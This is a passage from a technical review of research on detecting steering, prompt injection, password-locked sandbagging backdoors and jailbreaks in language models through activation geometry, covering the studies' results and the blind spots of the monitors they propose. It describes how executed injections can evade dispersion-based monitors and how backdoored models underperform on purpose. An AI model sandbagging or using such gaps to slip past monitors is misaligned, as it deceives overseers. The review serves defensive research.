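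Lost capability is also a separate effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 steering methods and baselines on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It scored how clearly the answers expressed a target concept, from 0 to 2, and tracked eleven side effects, including changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. More successful steering generally had larger side effects. A-PSR, a method that adjusts its strength to each activation, raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, while the eleven measures got worse by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges, respectively.

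Adding a plain difference of means, the case the algebra above describes, did much worse. On English prompts in the smaller model, it raised the concept score by only 0.31 points and lowered fluency by 0.26, also on a scale from 0 to 2. An instruction in the prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered fluency by only 0.01. On prompts in four other languages, the vector raised the concept score by about as much as it did in English, but lowered fluency by 0.58.

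At low strengths, steering sometimes improved abilities unrelated to the target, and reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses. Shrinkage from normalisation cannot explain this, because in the simple example it is the same whichever way the vector points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's representations of different concepts overlap, so steering along one also changes others. You could not tell from a fall in a general measure of diversity which abilities had improved and which had worsened.

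### Models that report being steered

The unchanged covariance does not make steering hard to detect. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, treat it as a shift of the mean in a cloud with a normal distribution. If the detector knows the steering vector and the activation to expect without it, the best test is a linear score. Steering moves this score by

√(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s)

standard deviations. In the 100-dimensional example this is 30, so detection would be almost perfect although the centred participation ratio has not changed. If the variance along s were 0.01 instead of 1, the shift would be 300 standard deviations. Vectors in low-variance directions, such as those that Cai and colleagues found, are therefore especially easy to detect for someone who knows where to look.

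Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven language models to report whether a steering vector had been injected into them and which concept it represented. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections and named the concept in 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. Before fine-tuning, no model had detected more than 8.1%.

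None of the fine-tuned models gave a false alarm in the main test, but it had only 125 clean trials, so the true rate could still be about 2%. In a separate test with injections at different token positions, Gemma 2 9B gave false alarms in 4% to 6% of clean trials. At rates like these, false alarms would outnumber real detections if attacks are rare.

The models had learned to recognise certain directions rather than any general disturbance. When the researchers gave Gemma vectors of equal length from other extraction methods, the detection rate closely followed the vectors' similarity to the training vectors. It was 96% for the most similar vectors, 1% for a vector based on the direction of greatest variance and zero for a random direction. In an isotropic cloud like the one in the example, all these vectors would lower the uncentred diversity equally, so a detector that relied on that measure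 would have reported them equally often.

Detecting the injection did not help the models resist it. The researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often than before the fine-tuning. For Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because the original models often produced garbled text under strong steering, while the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent and gave the answer they were steered towards. The fine-tuning also did general damage. Gemma's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23% without any steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal behind the models' reports of steering does not feed back into the computation that chooses the answer.

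To find that signal, they subtracted Gemma's clean activations from its steered ones at every layer. At layer 28, where they injected the vectors, the differences for separate concepts pointed in different directions. Over the following layers, the differences rotated towards a shared direction. The researchers defined this direction as the average difference at the final layer across the training concepts. For 18 new concepts, the cosine similarity to it rose from about 0.2 to 0.75. Squaring these values gives the share of the differences' squared length that lies along the shared direction, which grew from about 4% to 56%.

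A single linear map plus a constant could predict the rotated difference from the injected vector. Adding the predicted difference directly at the final layer gave a report probability of 0.503, almost the same as normal steering (0.502). Adding the original steering vector there gave only 0.326. The unmodified Gemma transforms injected vectors in a similar way, but the differences predicted for it did not trigger a report in the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have redirected an existing process.

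The rotation does reduce diversity, since the effects of many different vectors end up largely along one direction. But this reduction appears in the differences between steered and clean activations, which a monitor can compute only by running an unsteered copy of the model on the same text.

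## Prompt injection and backdoors

The most direct evidence on how prompt injection and backdoors affect diversity comes from Fay and colleagues (ICLR 2026), who report that attacks cause "topological compression". This term refers to the loops in a cloud of activations, not the number of directions the cloud uses, so it is distinct from the concentration premise despite sounding similar.

### Persistent homology

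Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points at every scale by growing a ball around each point. When two balls touch, a line connects their centres, and when lines connect three points to each other, a filled triangle covers the space between them.

At the start, every point is a separate component, and components merge as lines connect them. Sometimes the lines form a loop around a gap, and the loop disappears once triangles fill the gap. A barcode records each component and loop as a bar from the distance at which the feature appears (its birth) to the distance at which it ends (its death).

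For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 start as four separate components. At a distance of 1, the sides connect, the components merge into one, and a loop appears. At a distance of 1.41, the diagonals connect and triangles fill the square. The barcode therefore has three component bars that end at 1, one that never ends, and a loop bar from 1 to 1.41.

If the square's sides were twice as long, the loop would last from 2 to 2.83. A wider cloud of the same shape therefore has the same number of loops, but they appear later and last longer.

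The number of loops is also a poor guide to rank. A flat honeycomb of points has many loops but varies in only two directions. A set of 101 points that are all the same distance apart has no loops, because every line and triangle appears at once, but it varies equally in 100 directions, the most possible for 101 points.

### The data

Fay and colleagues studied prompt clouds, made of last-token activations, in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters from the Phi-3, Mistral and Llama 3 families. The inputs came from TaskTracker, a dataset that Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) released with *Get my drift?*. The dataset's test set has 31,134 clean inputs and the same number of poisoned ones. Each input combines a user's request with a retrieved text, which in the poisoned inputs also contains an attacker's instruction, such as a coding task or a harmful question.

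TaskTracker uses a template to instruct the model to begin its response to each input by listing the requests it is about to carry out. The last token's activation therefore comes from just before the model starts this list, and a poisoned input may add an item to the list.

A barcode for the whole set would take too much computing power, so Fay and colleagues drew 64 random subsamples of 4,096 activations for each condition and layer and computed a barcode for each subsample. They then reduced each barcode to 41 summary statistics, such as the number of loops and their average birth.

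### Topological compression

Poisoned clouds typically had fewer loops than clean ones, and their loops appeared at larger distances and lasted longer. Their components also merged at larger distances, which means that neighbouring points lay further apart. The table compares the two kinds of cloud in a middle layer and the last layer of three models.

| Model | Layer | Number of loops | Mean birth of loops | Mean lifetime of loops |
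|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16 | −155 | +0.24 | +0.005 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | −166 | +14.7 | +0.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | −18 | +0.32 | +0.008 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | −192 | +18.3 | +0.59 |
| Phi3-mini (3.8B) | 16 | −49 | +1.78 | +0.047 |
| Phi3-mini (3.8B) | 32 | +136 | +1.01 | +0.041 |

Phi3-mini is an exception in its last layer, where the poisoned clouds had more loops. In Llama 3 70B, the difference in the number of loops changed sign from layer to layer without a clear trend. Mixtral's loops lasted longer under attack in most layers but not in the last one.

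One would expect later merging and longer lifetimes if the poisoned cloud were simply larger, as with the doubled square. Of the three main signs, only the number of loops does not depend on size, and it is also the only sign with exceptions, which occur in two of the six models.

None of these statistics measures rank. Fay and colleagues write that attacks produce "larger loops in fewer directions", but a barcode does not count directions. A more spread-out cloud with fewer loops could have a higher, lower or unchanged effective rank. Calling this pattern "compression" can confuse readers, and later work has repeated the claim without mentioning the wider spread. For example, *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* (2026) summarises the finding as a simplification of the structure of the latent space (the space of activations).

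*The Shape of Vulnerability* (Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "topological compression", but for an opposite pattern. Tsai and colleagues studied attention maps in small models such as BERT and DistilGPT2, treating the tokens of one prompt as points and counting two tokens as close if attention between them was high. They placed adversarial prefixes before ordinary prompts and compared 20 to 50 samples per condition. Under attack, loops appeared earlier and disappeared sooner, which they consider consistent with Fay and colleagues' result. However, the prefixes made the attacked prompts longer, and the added length alone could change the number and timing of the loops.

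### The password-locked models

For their backdoor case, Fay and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 3,347 synthetic questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question appeared twice in training, once with a password and the correct answer, and once with no password and a wrong answer. The resulting models are "locked", meaning that they answer such questions wrongly unless the prompt includes the password.

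In most backdoors the trigger starts the unwanted behaviour, but here the password stops it. The locked state therefore corresponds to the poisoned prompts in the injection test. The table shows how the locked clouds differed from the unlocked ones.

| Layer | Llama 3 8B, number of loops | Llama 3 8B, mean birth | Mistral 7B, number of loops | Mistral 7B, mean birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +0.01 | −27 | +0.01 |
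| 8 | −28 | +0.34 | −14 | +0.19 |
| 16 | −135 | +0.05 | −11 | −0.04 |
| 24 | −62 | +0.12 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 32 | −28 | +0.98 | −9 | −14.6 |

Llama shows roughly the same pattern as under prompt injection. In Mistral, the effect on when loops appear reverses from layer 16 onwards. In its last layer, loops appeared 14.6 units earlier in the locked state than in the unlocked state, whereas prompt injection had delayed them by 14.7. The locked state still had slightly fewer loops in most layers. Both attacks therefore tend to reduce the number of loops, but they do not consistently widen the spread, so the claim of one consistent signature is too strong.

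In this test, only the unlocked prompts contain the password, so some of the difference may come from that extra text and not from the model's hidden behaviour. Giving the same password to the original models, which had not learned it, would help separate the two effects, but Fay and colleagues do not report this control.

### Local dispersion

The measure most relevant to the hypothesis is in the paper's appendix. It starts from activation differences. For each input, Fay and colleagues subtracted the activation that the model produces for the user's request alone from the one it produces for the request and the retrieved text together. They then found the 30 nearest neighbours of each difference vector and computed the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the neighbours' principal directions, from largest to smallest. The local dispersion ratio is

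local dispersion ratio = (λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / λ₁

If the top direction has a share p₁ of the variance, the ratio equals 1/p₁ − 1, so a higher ratio means that less of the variance lies along that direction. The ratio is a local version of the count 1/p₁ from the section on measurement, minus one. The mean ratios in the graphs range from about 3 to 4.75, so the top direction accounts for roughly 17% to 25% of the variance among neighbours.

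In early layers, clean inputs had a higher ratio than poisoned ones, as the concentration premise predicts. Around layer 16, this pattern often reversed. Fay and colleagues also split the injections by outcome and show the results for a Llama 3 model. In the middle layers, injections that the model executed or ignored had a higher ratio than clean prompts, and only refused injections had a lower ratio.

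The average cosine distance between pairs of the same difference vectors shows a similar pattern. In deeper layers, the vectors for poisoned inputs usually pointed in more varied directions than those for clean inputs. Llama 3 70B was again an exception, with less varied directions for poisoned inputs in its middle layers.

The size of the dispersion effect is uncertain. Fay and colleagues tried several numbers of neighbours and chose 30 because it gave the largest gap between clean and poisoned inputs, which makes the gap look bigger than if they had fixed the number in advance. The outcome labels may also contain errors. They probably come from the TaskTracker work, in which GPT-4 judged only one answer to each prompt, and the model had written that answer without the template. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that an injection with no visible effect might have succeeded on another attempt.

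### Consequences for the first two premises

The middle layers are the main problem for the concentration premise. These results suggest that a monitor that raised an alarm whenever local dispersion in those layers fell below the level for clean prompts would tend to flag injections the model had refused and miss those it had carried out. An early-layer monitor would do better on this dataset, but the early layers may respond more to the wording of the text than to its effect on the model.

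The results also contradict the deliberation premise, that narrow activations mean a model has stopped weighing alternatives. If that were true, executed injections should have the narrowest activations, but they raised dispersion. High dispersion can't be treated as the sign of a captured model either, because it also rose for ignored injections, which the model's answer neither followed nor mentioned.

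Fay and colleagues suggest that the model devotes extra capacity to elaborating an injected instruction and stops doing so when it refuses. This explanation fits the executed and refused injections better than the ignored ones. The template may be a simpler explanation. A model about to list its requests may represent the injected request even if it would not act on it in a normal answer, and the injected requests cover many subjects. Refusals tend to begin in similar ways, which could make their activations more similar. The refused injections themselves are probably also more alike, since models refuse harmful questions more often than coding tasks.

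The ratio compares 30 different prompts with each other, so it does not measure how many alternatives the model represents within one prompt. A low ratio for refused injections could mean that the model reached the same decision in many similar cases, even if it represented many alternatives before each decision.

### Perfect scores on batches

A logistic regression classifier trained on the barcode statistics distinguished clean from poisoned subsamples with 100% accuracy in all six models. But each subsample contained 4,096 activations, all from clean prompts or all from poisoned ones, and samples that large make even tiny differences easy to detect.

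Suppose a property of an activation differs between clean and poisoned prompts by a tenth of a standard deviation. A classifier given one activation would be right about 52% of the time. The average over 4,096 independent activations has 1/64 of the standard deviation, so the same difference becomes 6.4 standard deviations. A classifier given the average would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

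The batches also overlap heavily. If Fay and colleagues drew them independently from the full sets, each activation had a 13% chance of being in any given batch. With about 45 training batches per condition, around 99.8% of the activations in a test batch would also have appeared in training. The perfect score shows that the two collections have different shapes, but not that the classifier would recognise a new collection of attacks.

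Linear classifiers did nearly as well on the harder task of classifying single activations. Fay and colleagues trained three such classifiers on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned activations from Mistral 7B.

| Layer | Linear discriminant analysis | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Barcodes (batches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
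| 16, 24 and 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods separate the two conditions well, and present barcodes mainly as a way to interpret the difference. For a monitor, linear methods have the advantage of working on a single prompt. Smaller batches would make barcodes slightly more practical, and in the middle and last layers of Mistral, 30 batches of only 100 activations per condition were enough for perfect classification.

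Real traffic would also mix clean and poisoned prompts. If attackers poisoned one prompt in a thousand, a batch of 4,096 would contain about four attacks, which would hardly change its barcode.

One analysis by Fay and colleagues needs only a single prompt. They plotted each coordinate of an activation as a point, with its value in one layer on one axis and its value in the next layer on the other, and added up the lifetimes of all loops in the plot. In Mistral, attacked prompts had a lower total than clean ones in early layers and diverged upwards from around layer 12. The Llama 3 8B curves crossed at layer 15 or later, while in Phi3-mini clean prompts had the higher total throughout. Shuffling the coordinates removed the signal, so the signal depends on how particular coordinates change between layers. This measure does not count directions either, and whether attacked prompts score higher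 or lower than clean ones depends on both the model and the layer.

### The mixture of attacks

A varied collection of attacks could change the shape of a prompt cloud even if no single attack narrowed or widened it. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) found that ordinary instructions mostly translate activations, shifting them all by about the same vector. If injections work similarly, each kind moves its own group of activations to a different place.

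A cloud of clean activations with a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions has a typical (root-mean-square) distance between points of 14.1 and a participation ratio of 100. If attackers use three kinds of injection equally often, and each kind shifts its activations by a vector of length 10, perpendicular to the other two, the three groups add a variance of 33.3 in each of two directions. The typical distance then rises to 18.3, while the participation ratio falls to about 11. If every injection instead shifted its activation in its own random direction, also by a vector of length 10, the typical distance would rise to 20 and the participation ratio would stay at about 100. The injections widen the cloud in both cases but change its shape only in the first, and even there they do not reduce the variety within any group.

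The local dispersion ratio is less vulnerable to this problem, because an activation's 30 nearest neighbours would mostly come from its own group. The ratio can still reflect how much the injections within each group vary.

The two TaskTracker collections differ in more than the injections. The clean test inputs use texts from HotPotQA, a set of questions that usually come with several paragraphs. Most of the poisoned inputs use single paragraphs from another set, SQuAD, and contain a mixture of 6,000 coding tasks and harmful questions. A further 250 jailbreak prompts appear in HotPotQA texts. Source, length or subject could therefore explain some of the difference between the clouds.

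Fay and colleagues ran controls to test whether random sampling could explain the gap in local dispersion between clean and poisoned inputs. They split the clean inputs into two groups and compared the groups' dispersion, then did the same with the poisoned inputs. The differences were close to zero, so sampling does not explain the gap. They also report that comparing two random mixtures of clean and poisoned inputs reproduced the gap, but two random halves of one pool should not differ systematically. The corresponding graph in the appendix probably compares clean with poisoned inputs instead, since its legend reads "Clean vs Poisoned".

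A test on new attacks has similar limits. Fay and colleagues took malicious emails from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which some participants were trying to evade the TaskTracker detector, and compared them with 100 clean emails written by a language model. At layer 16 of Mistral, the clean cloud had 12 loops with a median birth of 69, and the attacked cloud had 4 with a median birth of 85. However, the attacked cloud also had fewer points, since its barcode began with 50 components and the clean one with 64. Fewer points tend to form fewer loops and to lie further apart. The gap between median birth and median death was also smaller for the attacked cloud, at 1.3 compared with 2.2, which suggests that its loops did not last longer.

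A better control would compare the same request and the same text with and without an injection. The TaskTracker training set already contains 418,110 such pairs of clean and poisoned inputs. Researchers could also pad the clean text with a harmless sentence of the same length as the injection.

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a linear detector for Phi3-mini. Both the clean and the poisoned texts contained an extra question on the same topic, but only the poisoned ones told the model to answer it. The detector's area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell to 0.58 in an early layer but stayed at 0.997 in a later one. Early-layer differences between clean and poisoned inputs may therefore come largely from unusual text. Clean prompts had the higher ratio only in early layers, so this weakens the one part of the dispersion result that supports the concentration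 premise.

### Position and direction

Other research on injections and backdoors mostly finds that activations move to a different place, which need not change their diversity. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), inputs with a trigger formed separate clusters in the last layer of backdoored models. The clusters appear in t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional data in two dimensions without preserving the size of clusters, so the plots cannot show whether the triggered activations were less spread out. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding a trigger to harmful prompts moved their activations towards those of harmless prompts. A monitor that detects harmful prompts by where their activations normally lie could miss such an attack, but the shift does not imply that the activations have a lower rank.

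Representational diversity falls in at least one case. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports that in backdoored models that reason in activations instead of words, inputs containing the trigger converge on similar activations.

Compliance with an injection can also depend on a few directions even when the activations vary along many. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) replaced activations in Qwen3-4B to change whether the model complied with an injection. Replacing all 2,560 coordinates changed the outcome in 90.5% of cases, and replacing only the part along eight principal directions changed it in 81.0%. With a slightly different method, eight learned directions worked in 85.7% of cases and eight random ones in 38.1%. These results identify directions that affect the decision, but the activations may still vary along hundreds of others.

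*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) builds a defence on a related assumption, that instructions occupy a compact region inside the much larger variation that comes from the facts in a text. If so, an injected instruction would hardly change the overall diversity of the representations, and a detector would work better if it measured them along the direction that separates instructions from other text.

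## Jailbreaks and other adversarial prompts

Research on jailbreaks does not show a consistent loss of dimension or entropy. Some measures rise under attack, one falls in two models and rises in a third, and several detectors show only that adversarial prompts differ from benign ones. The text of jailbreaks also varies widely: some are fluent role-play stories, some hide a request in code or a cipher, and some end in a string of near-random characters found by an optimisation program. These differences in wording could by themselves raise or lower a measure of diversity.

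### Dimension and surprisal

The intrinsic dimension of a token cloud tends to rise with the prompt's average surprisal (see the section on measurement). A token's surprisal is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to that token given the preceding text. Viswanathan and colleagues explain the link in three steps, starting at the last layer.

1. Unembedding is a linear operation, so the logits should form a cloud of about the same dimension as the last layer's activations. The correlation between the two dimensions was 0.98.
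2. The softmax function turns each token's logits z into probabilities. The entropy of these probabilities is ln Σ exp(zᵥ) − Σ zᵥ exp(zᵥ) / Σ exp(zᵥ), where each sum runs over the vocabulary. It depends only on where the logits lie, so the average entropy of a prompt depends on the region that its cloud of logits covers. In Llama 3 8B, the dimension of the logits and the average entropy had a correlation of 0.6.
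3. Entropy is the surprisal to expect if the model's probabilities are right. Over a thousand tokens, the average surprisal should therefore be close to the average entropy, and in Llama it was.

The correlation already appears in early layers, probably because the dimension there correlates with the dimension at the last layer (above 0.6).

The step from logits to entropy is the weakest. In the idealised case from the section on measurement, mean entropy rises from 1.93 for 10 tokens to 3.28 for 40, but real logits need not behave this way. In Llama, the correlation between dimension and entropy is 0.6, so dimension accounts for only about 36% of the variation in entropy.

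If the link between surprisal and dimension holds for jailbreaks, whether a jailbreak raises or lowers the dimension of the token cloud should depend on how the attacker writes. A suffix of near-random characters has high surprisal and should raise the dimension. A fluent story or a phrase repeated many times may lower it, but neither change would show whether the model had complied.

### A classifier on the layer profile

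Viswanathan and colleagues also tested whether intrinsic dimension can reveal malicious prompts. They computed it at every layer of Llama 3 8B and trained a logistic regression classifier on these values, which together form the layer profile. Each of their three datasets had 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. They trained a second classifier on the average entropy of the next-token predictions that the tuned lens decodes from each layer. They also tested two safety models that judge a prompt by its text.

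| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | Predictive entropy | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALICIOUS | 94% | 96% | 64% | 58% |
| JAILBREAK | 92% | 65% | 53% | 52% |
| ATTACK | 90% | 98% | 80% | 67% |

These accuracies do not show that attacks lower the dimension. Logistic regression can give each layer a positive or negative weight, so the classifier could be just as accurate if attacks raised the dimension at every layer. It could also detect attacks that left the average over layers unchanged. For example, if attacks raised the dimension by two at layer 5 and lowered it by two at layer 20, the difference between the two layers would change by four, and the classifier could use that difference.

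Another problem with the ATTACK result is that its benign texts came from the Pile, a general text collection, so the classifier may have learned to distinguish instructions to a chatbot from web pages, code and scientific papers. Ordinary genres already differ in intrinsic dimension by a few units.

Short prompts reduced the accuracy of the dimension classifier, but not equally on all datasets.

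| Prompt length in tokens | MALICIOUS, dimension | MALICIOUS, entropy | JAILBREAK, dimension | JAILBREAK, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 79% | 97% | 60% | 94% |
| 200–300 | 85% | 98% | 68% | 93% |
| 300–400 | 87% | 97% | 59% | 88% |
| 400–500 | 91% | 97% | 68% | 98% |

On MALICIOUS, the accuracy of dimension rose steadily with prompt length, as expected of an estimator that needs many points. On JAILBREAK, it stayed between 59% and 68% for prompts of up to 500 tokens but reached 92% on longer ones. The accuracy of predictive entropy fell from at least 88% on the shorter prompts to 65% on the longer ones. Estimation error is unlikely to explain both changes, so the long prompts in this dataset may differ from the short ones in some way other than length. Below 500 tokens, entropy was more accurate than dimension on all three datasets.

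The comparison with the safety models is also uneven, because Viswanathan and colleagues trained their own classifiers on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest, but used the safety models as released. A fairer test is to train on one dataset and test on another. The dimension classifier transferred well when trained on MALICIOUS or ATTACK, which suggests that the malicious prompts in different collections have something in common, possibly a style of writing.

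### Higher local dimension in a separate network

One detector does find a clear direction of difference, with adversarial prompts having the higher local dimension, which is the opposite of what the concentration premise predicts. Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, report an average of 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for benign ones. However, they measured this in the activations of a separate small convolutional network, so that the detector would not depend on the model under attack. They trained this network to recognise which of four benign collections a prompt came from.

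Each prompt is one point in the network's second-to-last layer. Let μ be the average distance from this point to its k nearest neighbours and w the distance to the furthest of them. If the points are spread evenly in d dimensions, μ / (w − μ) is about d. CurvaLID's published formula also multiplies this ratio by k, so its values may not be comparable with other estimates of dimension, but they can still be used to compare the two classes.

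A high value can simply mean that a prompt lies far from all the others. Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3 give 2 / (3 − 2) = 2. If the prompt moves away until the distances are 101, 102 and 103, the value rises to 102 / (103 − 102) = 102, although the neighbours still lie in the same few directions. The network had learned only from benign prompts, so it could easily place unfamiliar attacks far from the other prompts.

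Yung and colleagues also measured curvature, which grows with the angle between the vectors of consecutive words and with the vectors' lengths. Curvature was at least 30% higher for adversarial prompts in the network's convolutional layers but only about 10% higher in the input word vectors (5.42 compared with 4.91), so the network produced much of the difference. A classifier that used both curvature and local dimension labeled 99.2% of prompts correctly. Outlier detectors trained without any attacks reached about 90% accuracy, which is consistent with attacks lying far from benign text.

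The study's results for token clouds are less encouraging. Treating each word as a point and the other words in the prompt as its possible neighbours gave an average local dimension of about 10 for most datasets, whether benign or adversarial. The nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words such as articles and conjunctions. An estimate for the whole prompt did no better, because it mainly tracked prompt length (correlation 0.92). These results come from word vectors and may not hold in the middle layers of a large model, but they show that prompt length and common words can easily hide an attack's effect.

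### The level and the trend of predictive entropy

An attack could change a model's average uncertainty, or how that uncertainty develops over the prompt. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects. They used the logit lens to compute predictive entropy at every token position in eight layers of three models, without training a classifier.

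They measured the trend with Kendall's tau, which is the share of all pairs of positions in which entropy rises from the earlier position to the later one, minus the share in which it falls. Suppose the entropies at four positions are 5, 4, 4.5 and 2. The later value is lower in five of the six pairs, so tau is (1 − 5) / 6, or −0.67. The reverse order has the same average, 3.9, but a tau of +0.67. A simpler measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in a given direction.

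Entropy tended to fall over the course of harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen, and to rise in Gemma. The other rows of the table give the area under the ROC curve, averaged over six pairs of harmful and benign datasets. The middle layer is at about 69% of each model's depth.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in harmful prompts | falls | falls | rises |
| Monotonicity, middle layer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
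| Kendall's tau, middle layer | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Average entropy, middle layer | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Highest entropy, middle layer | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Standard deviation, middle layer | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Average entropy, last layer tested | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal lies mainly in the trend in entropy. The trend measures are more consistent across models, but the level of entropy is more informative than this conclusion suggests. Average entropy in the last layer worked well in two models, and in Gemma the highest entropy in the prompt did better than either trend measure. The scores for the level do not show whether adversarial prompts have higher or lower entropy, because they seem to use whichever direction separates the prompts better.

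The trend also fails as a sign of harmful intent. When the benign prompts came from JailbreakBench, where harmless requests are worded much like harmful ones, the monotonicity scores fell to 0.35 in Llama and Qwen and to 0.44 in Gemma. A score below 0.5 means the harmless prompts tended to show the supposed attack pattern more strongly than the harmful ones. For example, a request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste had a tau of −0.67 in Llama. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the reversal to the wording and structure of the prompts. Length might also contribute, and they leave comparisons with simple length and topic detectors to future work.

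The harmful prompts in these experiments are mostly direct requests from standard test sets rather than jailbreaks, and the experiments did not measure whether the models complied. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7b are also base models, without the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse. The results therefore describe how models process the text of harmful requests more than how a jailbreak overcomes a refusal.

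### Attention and localised changes

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use a warning signal in the opposite direction, a rise in attention entropy. They scale the entropy so that 0 means a head attends to a single token and 1 means it attends equally to all the tokens it can read. They argue that the absolute value is unreliable because harmless prompts can produce broad attention and short or encoded attacks can produce narrow attention. TERM therefore compares attention during the answer with attention during the last part of the same prompt. If attention stays more diffuse than this baseline, TERM shrinks or reverses what one layer adds to the residual stream.

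In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average defence rate across seven kinds of jailbreak from 38% to 97%, while the model refused 1.4% of harmless requests on sensitive topics. Without the prompt baseline, it refused 78% of them. These results are good evidence for comparing a prompt with itself, but weaker evidence that jailbreaks in particular make attention diffuse. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless answers can also cause sustained deviations. When they allowed TERM to shrink the layer's contribution but not reverse it, the defence rate dropped to 42%, which means that much of the benefit comes from the strength of the intervention. Attention entropy separated harmful requests almost perfectly from benign ones in some layers, but the benign ones were school mathematics problems, which differ from the harmful requests in much more than intent.

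Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found that jailbreaks cause localised changes rather than general disruption. They averaged attention maps and activation lengths separately over benign prompts and jailbreaks in three instruction-tuned models. The averages looked broadly similar, especially for activation lengths in Llama and Mistral, but subtracting one from the other revealed consistent differences at particular layers and token positions. If jailbreaks affect only a few tokens, a measure that pools the whole prompt could easily miss the change.

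However, the averaged maps cannot rule out a loss of diversity, because activations can keep their lengths while their directions converge. Averaging can also hide changes that occur at different positions in different prompts.

Kadali and Papalexakis then used the differences to block attacks. For each layer, they stacked the activations of many prompts into a three-dimensional array and approximated it as a sum of 20 simple patterns. A classifier used each prompt's weights on these patterns to estimate how strongly the layer responded to a jailbreak, and the model skipped the layers with high estimates. In a Llama model whose refusal training others had removed, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and the model still answered 94 of 100 benign prompts normally. Skipping only the attention parts of those layers stopped 61 jailbreaks. These figures count garbled output as a successful defence,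 so they do not show that the model detected the attacks. The attacks were mostly hand-written role-play and rule-breaking instructions, and none used optimised suffixes.

### Losing one distinction

A jailbreak may work by making a harmful request look harmless inside the model. *Align in Depth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. The researchers applied the same disguises to both, such as hiding the request in a code-completion task, and trained linear classifiers on the last-token activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to tell the two apart. The classifiers were almost perfect on plain requests but only about 80% accurate on disguised ones. Because the harmless requests had the same disguises, the unusual format alone cannot explain the difference. However, the researchers had at most about a hundred requests for training, so a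 larger set might recover some of the lost accuracy.

Losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests can increase the overall diversity of a prompt cloud. Suppose activations have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, and equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests have means 6 units apart along one direction. The gap adds 9 to the variance in that direction, so the participation ratio is 109² / 199, or about 60. If a disguise removes the gap and changes nothing else, the ratio rises to 100. A monitor that looked for narrowing would then report more diversity when the model had lost the information it needed to refuse.

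Zhang and colleagues found that the distinction also fades while the model writes a harmful answer. Classifiers trained at successive token positions became less accurate after the answer began to give useful harmful detail. The surprisal of harmful answers was highest at the first token and fell sharply after the first two. From the second to the eighth token, it was about the same in the safety-trained Llama as in its pretrained version. The pretrained Llama showed similar surprisal on harmless answers, so the fall is not specific to attacks, even though it resembles an early commitment.

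*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite. At the end of the prompt, jailbreak activations often overlapped with those of benign prompts, but during the answer they moved towards the region of openly malicious requests. Llama-2-7B took more than 37 tokens to cross the warning threshold, while Vicuna-7B crossed it almost at once. The two findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. Liu and colleagues measured the distance to ordinary benign and malicious instructions, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared harmful answers with harmless answers to equally disguised requests. Both kinds of answer could move to the same region and become harder to tell apart there. Both findings concern the position of the activations, not their diversity.

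### Memory collapse in state space models

In one case outside transformers, collapse is the purpose of the attack. Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, studied Mamba, a state space model. Instead of attending to earlier tokens, such a model keeps a running state of fixed size. At each token, it multiplies the state by a transition matrix and adds the new input:

new state = A × old state + B × input

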